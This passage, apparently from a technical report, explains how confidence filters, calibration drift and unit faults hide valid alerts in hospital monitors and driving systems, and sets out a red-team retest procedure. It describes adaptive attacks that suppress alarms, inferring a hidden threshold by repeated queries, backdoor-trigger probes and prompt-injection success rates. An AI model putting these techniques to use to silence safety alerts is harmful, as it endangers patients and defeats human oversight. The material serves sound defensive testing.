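Compression has a smaller effect. Engineers can store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it fits on a bedside device, and this rounding shifts each gap slightly up or down. An alert with a gap of 1.40 has a confidence of 0.802. If rounding reduces the gap to 1.37, the confidence is 0.797 and the filter drops the alert. Rounding errors this small can hide only alerts close to the threshold, and some alerts that were just below it will now appear.

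A new sensor can shift many patients' gaps in the same direction. Suppose a hospital buys pulse probes that read slightly higher oxygen levels than the old ones, and this lowers every patient's gap by 0.7. The alert with a gap of 2.0 now has a gap of 1.3, or a confidence of 0.79, and disappears. If the whole ward changes probes at once, the ranking stays the same. If half the beds keep the old probes, patients on the new ones rank below equally sick neighbours, which gives an evaluator a chance to notice.

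### Calibration drift in hospitals

Patients, treatments and measurements change even if the model stays the same. A model often still ranks patients fairly well in new settings while its calibration worsens over time, a problem called calibration drift. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* deals with a related problem in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. The complication its model predicts occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another.

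If nothing else differed, a model fitted to the lower rate and used at the higher one would understate each patient's odds by a factor of about 4.4. A patient with a true risk of 81% would get a score of 50%, well below a filter threshold of 0.80. The researchers corrected their model by adding the same amount to every patient's log-odds, which corrects the average predicted risk without changing how patients are ranked.

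Drift can also build up within one hospital. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated different retraining schedules for a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. With weekly retraining, ECE was 0.031 and the calibration intercept was 0.034. With no retraining, they rose to 0.052 and 0.321. The intercept is a correction to the log-odds, and a positive value generally means the predicted risks are too low. *Perioperative risk scores* explains this for overall calibration, a closely related measure. If every prediction were too low by 0.321 in log-odds, a child with a true risk of 80% would get a score of 74%.

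Drift can increase alerts instead of hiding them. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports that a thyroid cancer model still ranked patients well at an outside hospital, with an AUROC close to 0.90, but that there were only 61 actual cases for every 100 it predicted. In an alerting system, an error in that direction would produce more false alarms, which might then lead staff to raise the threshold.

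Two other clinical papers propose regular corrections. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* suggests recalculating the alert threshold at intervals from recent local cases, while tracking false alarms and misses, but doesn't test this in use. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alert design that measures ECE over a moving window of recent cases with known outcomes and recalibrates the scores if the error stays too high.

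That check is useful, but ECE can improve while valid alerts disappear, as it did when the hospital monitor lost twenty alerts. The design corrects scores with isotonic regression, which sorts them into steps and gives every patient on a step the same probability. If a refit lowers one step from 0.81 to 0.79, a filter set at 0.80 removes the alerts for every patient on that step at once.

### Scores that change meaning between programs

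The hospital monitor's model, score calculator and filter must all interpret the score the same way. The table lists four hypothetical faults that affect the alert whose confidence is 0.88.

| Fault | What the filter compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator sends uncertainty, and the filter expects confidence | 0.12 with 0.80 | Drops every alert, because this score never exceeds 0.5 with two classes |
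| An administrator enters the threshold as a percentage | 0.88 with 80 | Drops every alert |
| A program cuts the score to one decimal place, and the rule requires more than 0.8 | 0.8 with 0.8 | Drops every alert with a confidence below 0.9 |
| The score doesn't arrive, and the software fills in zero | 0 with 0.80 | Drops this alert |

In all four cases, the model's log still contains the correct prediction at 0.88. The opposite unit error, sending 88 to a filter that expects 0.88, would let every alert through. Staff would soon complain about the extra alerts, but they may take much longer to notice that alerts have stopped.

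A missing score recorded as zero is also dangerous for an uncertainty alarm, because zero uncertainty looks like complete certainty. A safer design would treat a missing score as a reason to alert someone. An insider could introduce any of these faults on purpose and later call it an accident.

### Filters tightened to reduce false alarms

Staff who get too many false alarms have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, but the price of a missed hazard is easy to overlook. The bedside design in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* chooses the threshold that minimises the expected cost of both mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed event. If the predicted risk p is calibrated, showing the alert is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the best threshold is

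τ = F / (F + M)

By this formula, a threshold of 0.80 is correct only if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a missed deterioration. At 0.90, the ratio is nine. If a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.10. A hospital would find the first two ratios hard to defend but could still end up with one of those thresholds, because nurses experience every false alarm and never see the alerts the filter dropped.

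Concern about false alarms also influenced the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so when the car detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second or until the operator took over. Meanwhile, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

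| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and began the hold |
| 0.2 | The hold ended, and an alert sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

In the crash, a hold that designers added because they worried about false alarms delayed a valid alert until it was almost useless. The hold ran on a timer, so the crash isn't evidence that a confidence filter dropped a low-scoring alert.

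The hold was only part of the delay. The software took 4.4 seconds after detecting the pedestrian to recognise an emergency, largely because each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. This resembles the faults between programs described above, except that the software lost a tracking history instead of a score.

Removing the hold would not have prevented the collision by itself. The software let deceleration increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so reaching its 7 m/s² limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. An earlier alert might have helped the operator a little, but she didn't look back at the road until about one second before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

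Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. It is a clearer example of a configuration choice that removes warnings. After the crash, Uber made both functions available again, kept each object's tracking history when its classification changed, and let the software brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only soften an impact.

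### Records that show no misses

Suppose 100 patients deteriorate in a month and the filter hides the alerts for 30 of them. If staff review only the alerts that appeared, they count 70 real events and 70 alerts, so they record a recall of 100% when the true figure is 70%. Leaving the hidden cases out of the count makes a stricter filter look like an improvement.

| Filter | Real events with an alert | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Recorded recall | True recall |
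|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 of 100 | 200 | 31% | 100% | 90% |
| Medium | 70 of 100 | 80 | 47% | 100% | 70% |
| Strict | 40 of 100 | 20 | 67% | 100% | 40% |

Filtering errors can also carry over into the model when it is updated. Suppose the filter drops 40 alerts with an average confidence of 0.75, and 30 of those patients are deteriorating. If the database records every dropped alert as "no event", the next recalibration counts all 40 as false alarms and lowers similar scores towards zero. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.70 would then no longer restore such alerts. Retraining on the same records would teach the model to classify such patients as stable.

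To find the hidden events, staff need information from outside the alert system, such as discharge diagnoses, a random sample of dropped alerts, or test cases with a known hazard.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

US regulators ran into a related problem with crash records while investigating Tesla's driver assistance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives the car under the driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether that software warns drivers in time.

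NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 and upgraded it on March 18, 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The document opening that analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for analysis. In the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. In additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

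Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes that Tesla's data and labelling methods kept the company from identifying crashes consistently, which may have led to under-reporting. The hospital's hidden alerts may also have been undercounted.

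These documents don't establish why the warnings were late or missing. A threshold may have held them back, or the software may never have recognised the glare or dust. In a July 2 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how the software identifies poor visibility and mentions confidence scores and sensor monitoring as possible methods. It also asks how long the software takes to issue an alert after visibility drops, and which alerts each crashed car produced. One category in the letter is "Non-Driver Facing", presumably for alerts that the car recorded but didn't show the driver.

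In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of its questions, including the one about alerts in each crash (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The deadline for the question about confidence scores remained August 12. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

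Updates can also repair a detector. Tesla released several updates for Summon, which moves a car by phone app, and some made the software miss fewer blocked cameras in wet and snowy weather. NHTSA then closed a separate investigation of Summon, citing few incidents and little harm, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*.

### A warning signal that weakens with the cameras

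*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, May 2026) measured how an experimental warning signal behaves when camera pictures get worse. The study used Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path and writes a short explanation of its plan. It ran the model on 1,996 driving clips, then again with the pictures altered in eight ways. A change of even one word in the explanation counted as a warning, and a shift of more than 5 metres in the planned path counted as unsafe.

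The last column of the table is calculated from their published percentages.

| Change to the pictures | Clips with an unsafe event | Recall of the warning signal | False-alarm rate | Unsafe events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | about 80 |
| Moderate noise | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | about 390 |
| Heavy noise | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | about 460 |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | about 520 |
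| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | about 80 |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | about 380 |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | about 380 |
| Glare | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | about 190 |

Recall fell from 78.7% with mild noise to 63.3% with severe noise, but was even lower with moderate noise. The number of missed events rose with each increase in noise, because noise made unsafe events more common and harder to detect. The model's explanations didn't indicate that the images had deteriorated, and it wrote that the lane ahead was clear with much the same confidence whether or not they had.

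This signal is not an uncertainty score, and no car could use it in this form, because it has to be compared with a clean copy of the same picture. The study also replayed recorded clips, so the altered plans never affected how a car moved. The 5 metres appear to be a combined distance over the 64 points of the planned path. If every point shifted equally, each would move about 0.6 metres, so many of these "unsafe" events may have been harmless. The result is still a reason to measure a warning system's recall in bad conditions as well as good ones.

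### Low-confidence labels and deliberate suppression

A system can show an uncertain alert with a low-confidence label instead of dropping it, but people may then ignore it. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true.

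If nurses treated labels in the same way, they would answer 60% of the alerts labelled 60%. If the labels were calibrated, 60 of every 100 such alerts would be real, and nurses with no other clue to which ones mattered would reach only 36 of those 60 patients. A temperature change that lowered a label from 88% to 73% could therefore reduce responses even without a filter. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the reliability of the whole alarm system, and nurses can also look at the patient.

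The design of the warning may matter too. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla to justify a 2024 change that turned its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers still get the alert, so the change weakened it without suppressing it. The request is not evidence that drivers responded more slowly.

Factories and refineries have long dealt with alarms that people switch off on purpose. Their main standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, allow this under controls that keep it visible. An operator may shelve a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it returns. Engineers may program the system to suppress an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is off. Maintenance staff may take an alarm out of service while they repair its sensor. Operators can call up lists of suppressed alarms, and any change to an alarm's settings needs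 a documented review.

In the sepsis system that Boussina and colleagues describe, a nurse's answer can block further alerts for eight or twelve hours, which is similar to shelving. A confidence filter is closer to programmed suppression but harder to justify, because an engineer can check that a pump is off, whereas the meaning of a low confidence score may change with the next update.

If a hospital adopted similar rules, any change to the temperature, the threshold or the default for a missing score would need the same review as a change to the alarm. Nurses could open a list of the alerts the filter dropped, and the system would record when an administrator raised the threshold, for example from 0.80 to 0.90.

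## What a red team tests after a fix

Recovering one lost alert doesn't prove that a fix works, because the fix may stop only the original attack or hide alerts that used to appear. A red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, can check for both problems by retesting the whole path from the sensor to the screen.

The sequence below combines separate findings and doesn't come from a published retest of an alarm in use. Research on evaluating defences supports steps 1 to 4 most directly, though that research mainly used public images and benchmark tasks. Steps 5 to 9 are mostly inferred from known failures, such as a backdoor that responds to a user name or an alert that disappears after the model has raised it.

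| Step | Input | Measurement | Pass condition | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the failure | The exact case that lost its alert, with the same settings | Whether the alert reaches the operator | It appears every time | A fix that never reached the running system |
| 2. Attack the fix | New attacks aimed at the new score | Share of known hazards that lose their alerts | No more than the agreed limit | A fix that stops only the old attack |
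| 3. Test both directions | The same cases, with the score pushed up and then down | Alerts lost in each direction | Both within the limit | A cure for overconfidence that creates underconfidence, or the reverse |
| 4. Measure alert recall | Known-positive cases at the thresholds in use | Share with an alert | No lower than before the fix | Lost alerts that accuracy doesn't count |
| 5. Break down the results | Cases from each subgroup, site and sensor type, including the affected region | Calibration, abstention and recall in each | Every group meets its own limit | A local loss hidden in an average |
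| 6. Compare versions | The same known-positive cases, run through old and new | Each alert that only the old version raised | The team can explain and accept every loss | Losses offset by gains elsewhere |
| 7. Change one irrelevant field | Pairs of cases that differ only in, say, a user name | Change in verdict, score and alert | No more change than between two identical runs | A backdoor trigger |
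| 8. Follow alerts to the screen | Known-positive cases entered where real data enter | Alerts at each stage, with times | Every alert is on the screen in time or in the log of dropped alerts | Faults after the model |
| 9. Count the cost | Ordinary cases and attacked ones | False alarms and escalations | Staff can handle the number | A fix that sends everything to people |

If the developer changes anything in order to pass one test, the team has to start again from the replay.

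### Agreeing the limits first

A retest needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For the hospital monitor, the threat model might describe an attacker who wants to keep a nurse from learning that a patient is deteriorating, knows exactly how the fix works, and can change any reading by up to 5% in up to 100 tries.

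The number of attempts can matter more than the method, so a developer could report very different attack success rates for the same model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that text injected into coding tasks misled an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

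Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret, such as a key, if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. An alarm threshold usually fails the second condition. An attacker who can adjust a score smoothly and see whether an alert appears can halve the range of possible thresholds with each try. If the threshold lies between 0.50 and 1.00, ten tries would narrow it to a range about 0.0005 wide.

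*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt the rules of engagement common in cybersecurity, which set the scope and limits of a test in advance. In a hospital, these rules should protect real patients' alerts. The team could run attacks on a copy of the system and use clearly marked test patients to check the live one. The rules should also set the pass limits before testing, because a developer who has seen a disappointing result may be tempted to call it acceptable.

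### Attacking the new score

Replaying the original attack after a fix takes little effort, but it tests only that attack. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness with no known cure as a class, and each working attack as a separate member. Passing the replay removes only one member of the class.

A defence called AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers", remained vulnerable after it was fixed. AAA distorts the scores a model returns to mislead attackers who use them to improve an attack. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), feedback from reviewers showed that an attacker could exploit the first version by following the misleading scores in reverse. AAA's developers then produced a version meant to resist this. *Dashed Line Defense* describes an attack that follows the scores in one direction until it stops making progress, then switches direction, and keeps alternating.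 It reduced the repaired model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that if a developer changes a defence after an evaluation, the next adaptive attack must take account of the change. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to testing a model on held-out data. A developer who keeps adjusting a fix until it survives the same attack is, in effect, training on the test data.

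An adaptive attack starts from the rule that the system now uses. Suppose the developer adds a distance score U₂ beside the original entropy score U₁, and the alarm sounds if either exceeds its threshold, τ₁ or τ₂. The attacker should then minimise

max(U₁/τ₁, U₂/τ₂)

The alarm does not sound once this value is 1 or less. An attack that still lowered only the entropy might leave the distance above its threshold, making the fix look much stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner avoided this mistake by tailoring their attack to the dropout detector.

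Some fixes randomise the score so that the attacker gets a different value each time. The attacker can cancel much of the randomness by sending the same input several times and averaging the results. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on small colour photographs with attacks of 1,000 steps, or 10,000 queries at ten queries per step. Attacks that used averaging succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and about 70% of the time against two others.

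*Random Logit Scaling*'s own defence, which multiplies the raw outputs by a random number, held up better. But it could still make a confidence filter drop an alert when there is no attack. In the hospital monitor, a raw gap of 2.0 gives "deteriorating" a confidence of 0.88. If the random number were 0.6 and the filter used the scaled outputs, the confidence would fall to 0.77, and a filter set at 0.80 would drop the alert.

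A developer might instead add a detector that rejects manipulated inputs. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (*Calibration Attacks*, 2024) tested three such detectors on attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answer. On one image dataset, a detector called SpectralDefense separated ordinary black-box adversarial images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. On overconfidence attacks, its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A red team therefore can't rely on a detector's published score if it was measured on attacks that change the answer.

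Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked each of seven confidence measures separately, using four models that answer questions about pictures and three sets of questions. The attacks had to leave the wording of each answer unchanged. Without an attack, the median AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or less, meaning that wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. An attacker without that knowledge still reduced it to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures that could be tested this way.

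They also tried an obvious fix for a compromised score, which is to read the confidence from a separate model. This worked when the attacker had no access to that model, worked less well when the attacker could query it, and failed when the attacker had its gradients. A red team that tested such a fix without attacking the second model would learn only that the old attack no longer worked.

Even serious adaptive testing can miss a working attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero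 attack success.

Some fixes still work when the attacker knows about them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a set of fixed rules outside the language model that limit which actions it can take. Progent cut the success rate of injected text from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues call this one small data point, because they tested a single weak model with one handmade attack template. The result fits with Canale's findings in alert triage, where the protection with the strongest evidence was a risk limit that the language model couldn't override.

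### Checking that the attack works

An attack may fail because the tester made a mistake, and Carlini and colleagues list several checks for this. Many small steps should work better than one large step, and allowing larger changes to the input should increase success until the attack succeeds nearly every time. If doubling the number of steps helps, the search stopped too early. Zeng and colleagues' single-step attack would have failed the check on larger changes, because the ensemble they attacked seemed to become safer as the changes grew.

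The most useful check on a fixed alert system is to run the new attack on the version from before the fix. If the attack can't suppress alerts in that version, which is known to be vulnerable, its failure against the fixed version is little evidence that the fix works.

Mistakes can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that adaptive attacks can contain bugs, and describes one whose changes could reach k times the intended limit of 8/255 after k stages, or 24/255 after three. Khanmohammadi and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by saving each altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image and running the model on it again. For the hospital monitor, the team should likewise write the altered readings to the patient record in its normal format and have the system read them back.

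The red team should count a case as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack removes the alerts for patients 1 and 2 out of five, and another removes those for patients 3 and 4. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who could choose between them would succeed on 80%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends this case-by-case calculation. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main result, which is better than averaging them.

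### Testing overconfidence and underconfidence

Obadinma and colleagues tested several fixes against their ACE-like attack, which can raise or lower confidence. The table gives their results for a 100-class image classifier.

| Fix | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Calibration with splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
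| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Spline calibration, which corrects the confidences by fitting a smooth curve, had the lowest error before the attack and the highest under it, so a tester who checked only clean data would have picked the worst of these fixes. AAA came close to the best, but the later alternating attack, which aimed to change the model's answers, shows why such a result needs an adaptive test.

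Compression scaling is Obadinma and colleagues' own defence. It assumes that attacks on an accurate model do most of their harm by lowering confidence, so it moves low confidences into a higher, narrower range. For a band that starts at a and has width w, and a new band that starts at a′ and has width w′, a confidence p becomes

p′ = a′ + (p − a)w′/w

A crude version for the hospital monitor might map confidence scores of 0.50 to 1.00 onto 0.80 to 1.00. A correct "deteriorating" alert that an attacker had lowered to 0.60 would rise to 0.84 and pass the filter. But a patient wrongly called stable with a confidence of 0.70 would rise to 0.88. That would reduce the entropy from 0.61 to 0.37 nats and silence an uncertainty alarm set at 0.50 nats. The fix that did best on calibration error could therefore disable the uncertainty alarm.

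Adversarial training tends to lower a model's confidence, so valid alerts can fall below a filter threshold set before the fix. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that adversarially trained models were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean data.

A red team that tests both directions also needs enough queries for the harder one. For one of Obadinma and colleagues' models, lowering a confidence of about 90% by ten points took 20 queries on average, while raising it by the same amount took 884. A team that stopped at 100 queries could conclude that overconfidence attacks don't work. ECE can again be misleading. On a set of German traffic signs, an attack on the same type of model raised its average confidence from 92.2% to 97.6%, yet its ECE fell from 0.040 to 0.029.

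### Measuring what passes the threshold

Researchers often report how well a score ranks cases across all thresholds, but a hospital ward uses only one. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting a curve over all thresholds for any defence that rejects inputs. The curve is useful for choosing a threshold, but whether the fix passes should depend on its performance at the threshold the ward uses.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues fixed the threshold before the attack, at a level that accepted 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

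The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) used attacks to lower the entropy of predictions on handwritten characters, discarded the most uncertain half and measured accuracy on the rest. Some defences that had been more accurate under stronger attacks did worse on this test at every attack strength.

A red team should also report results for ordinary faults. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same measures for clean, corrupted and attacked images side by side. For a standard adversarially trained model, the average error over all thresholds was 3.4% on clean images, 7.1% on corrupted ones and 23.4% under attack. A red team could use the same layout with alert recall in place of average error.

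### An invented retest of the hospital monitor

Suppose someone alters a deteriorating patient's readings until the monitor classifies her as stable with 0.95 confidence, and the uncertainty alarm does not go off. The developer then retrains the monitor on altered readings to fix the problem.

The ward shows a "deteriorating" alert if the monitor's confidence in that classification is at least 0.80. The alarm applies only to patients the monitor classifies as stable, and it calls a nurse if the confidence in that classification is below 0.80 (entropy above 0.50 nats). In the replay, the retrained monitor classifies the patient as stable with a confidence of 0.77, so the alarm sounds. A new attack aimed at the retrained model can't raise this confidence above 0.79.

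The developer then runs both versions on 1,000 recorded patients, 100 of whom are known to have deteriorated.

| Monitor's output and what the nurse gets | Deteriorating patients, old → new | Stable patients, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| "Deteriorating" at 0.80 or more: alert | 70 → 52 | 35 → 20 |
| "Deteriorating" below 0.80: nothing | 8 → 28 | 25 → 34 |
| "Stable" below 0.80: call to check | 6 → 14 | 60 → 120 |
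| "Stable" at 0.80 or more: nothing | 16 → 6 | 780 → 726 |

Accuracy rises from 91.8% to 92.6%. The alarm also improves as the developer intended, calling a nurse for 14 of the 20 deteriorating patients whom the new version wrongly calls stable (70%), compared with 6 of 22 before (27%). A developer who looked only at these results would release the update.

The retrained monitor fails the recall test. Through alerts and calls to check, a nurse learned about 76 of the 100 deteriorating patients with the old version but learns about only 66 with the new one. Even without an attacker, the filter now drops 28 correct predictions of deterioration instead of 8, because retraining made the monitor less confident in general.

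Comparing the same patients under both versions shows that the change is larger than ten alerts.

| | New version informs a nurse | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version informed a nurse | 57 | 19 |
| Old version didn't | 9 | 15 |

The new version misses 19 patients that the old one detected and detects nine that the old one missed. If it had detected 19 that the old one missed, recall would have stayed at 76%, and only a patient-by-patient comparison would have revealed the new misses. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend comparing attack results case by case, because averages can hide which cases changed.

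The team then examines the 19 records and finds that 14 of those patients wore a new type of pulse probe. Among the 40 deteriorating patients with that probe, recall has fallen from 75% (30 patients) to 45% (18 patients). Among the other 60, it has risen from 77% (46 patients) to 80% (48 patients). This is probably because the retraining data contained few readings from the new probe. The developer can check whether it did.

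Breaking down the results would also have found this, but only if the test set included enough patients with the new probe. Confidential Guardian has the same limitation. The team should therefore add cases from any region involved in the original failure and report counts as well as percentages, since one patient can change a small group's recall by several points.

Calibration and abstention need the same breakdown. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 16 image datasets. Entropy fell on most datasets, but the size of the drop depended on the dataset and the attack. Similarly, a hospital network can't assume that a result from one site or sensor applies to another.

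### Changing one irrelevant field

A backdoor may respond to a detail that should have no effect on the alert. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment, the detail was a user called Alice. To look for such a backdoor, the red team takes alerts known to be valid, replaces only the user name, and compares the results. For the hospital monitor, suitable fields to replace include the bed number, the record number and the serial number of a probe. Age and sex aren't suitable, because they may affect a patient's real risk.

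The team should compare confidence scores as well as verdicts, since a backdoor may lower the confidence and leave the answer correct. It also needs to run each unchanged case twice, because some verdicts change between runs, as they did in Canale's triage tests. A high miss rate for one user wouldn't prove that the name caused the misses, as Karlsen and Eilertsen found with clean models. If the model flagged the same alerts under other names, that would suggest a trigger.

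This test is quick enough to be worth running, but it can't rule out a backdoor. Trying 50 values in each of 12 fields on 100 known-positive cases takes 60,000 runs. At the 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert that Canale measured for language models, that is between 15 hours and about four days on one machine. The test would probably miss a trigger that uses a value nobody thought to try or that combines two fields. Testing every pair of fields would take 16.5 million runs, or nearly six months even at the faster speed.

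### Following alerts to the screen

Sinha and colleagues argue that red teams should test AI systems as a whole, because attackers use whichever part is weakest and safe components can combine into an unsafe system. They cite a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported a stage for scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities, and none of 69 papers on cyber red-teaming reported an attack on an AI component. A hospital would therefore need people with both kinds of experience, since a specialist in only one could miss part of an attack.

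The team should enter its test cases at the point where real readings arrive and count the alerts that come out of each program. In the invented retest, the new monitor correctly classified 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients. Of those 80 alerts, 52 should appear on the nurse's screen and the other 28 in the log of dropped alerts. If only 49 appear on the screen and the log still contains 28, three alerts were lost between the filter and the screen.

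Some of those may have an ordinary explanation, such as a rule like San Diego's that holds an alert until the nurse opens the chart or pauses alerts after the nurse answers one. A test that opens every chart immediately and never answers an alert wouldn't trigger either rule, so the team should repeat the test during a normal shift, with a nurse who answers alerts as usual.

The pass condition should also include a deadline for the alert, based on how long staff need to act. In the Uber crash, the alert reached the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

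Each entry in the log of dropped alerts should include the score, the threshold, and the version of the software that made the decision. The team can ask a clinician to review a sample of the dropped cases without seeing the scores. If many of those patients were deteriorating, the filter is too strict, even if every program works as designed.

### Counting false alarms and escalations

In the hypothetical retest, a system that called a nurse for all 1,000 patients would have a recall of 100%, but 900 of those calls would be unnecessary, and the system would be no better than having no monitor. Real fixes can come close to this. Hu and Su restored coverage by sending nearly every attacked case to a person.

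The retrained monitor already makes 140 false calls, up from 95 with the old one. The developer now has to recover the lost alerts without adding many more false calls. The table compares two ways of changing the thresholds, again with invented figures.

| Version | Filter threshold | Alarm threshold (confidence in "stable") | Alert recall | False calls | Original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
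| Old | 0.80 | 0.80 | 76% | 95 | Succeeds |
| New, thresholds unchanged | 0.80 | 0.80 | 66% | 140 | Fails |
| New, filter lowered | 0.70 | 0.80 | 88% | 162 | Fails |
| New, both lowered | 0.70 | 0.70 | 83% | 97 | Succeeds |

Lowering the filter threshold seems an easy choice when compared only with the current setting, because the hospital would reach 22 more deteriorating patients and make 22 more false calls. Compared with the old version, it would reach 12 more deteriorating patients and make 67 more false calls, or between five and six for each extra patient.

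Lowering both thresholds raises recall from 76% to 83% with only two more false calls than the old version, but it also lets the original attack work again. The patient in that attack has a confidence of 0.77 in "stable", which is now above the alarm threshold. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may not be worthwhile when attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm. On a ward, however, a missed deterioration can be fatal, so the hospital would have good reason to keep the alarm at 0.80 and find time for the extra calls. To discover that the lower thresholds let the attack through, it would have to run the replay again after changing them.

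## How many trials show that a fix holds, and what to check in service

A fix can pass every test and still fail on untested cases. Test results can give a statistical upper limit on how common those failures could be, but only if the test cases are independent and resemble those that occur in use. An attacker will look for cases that don't resemble the tested ones, and a later update can make the results out of date, so testing has to continue after the fix goes live.

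### What a test without misses supports

Suppose the repaired hospital monitor raises an alert on all n known-positive cases in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

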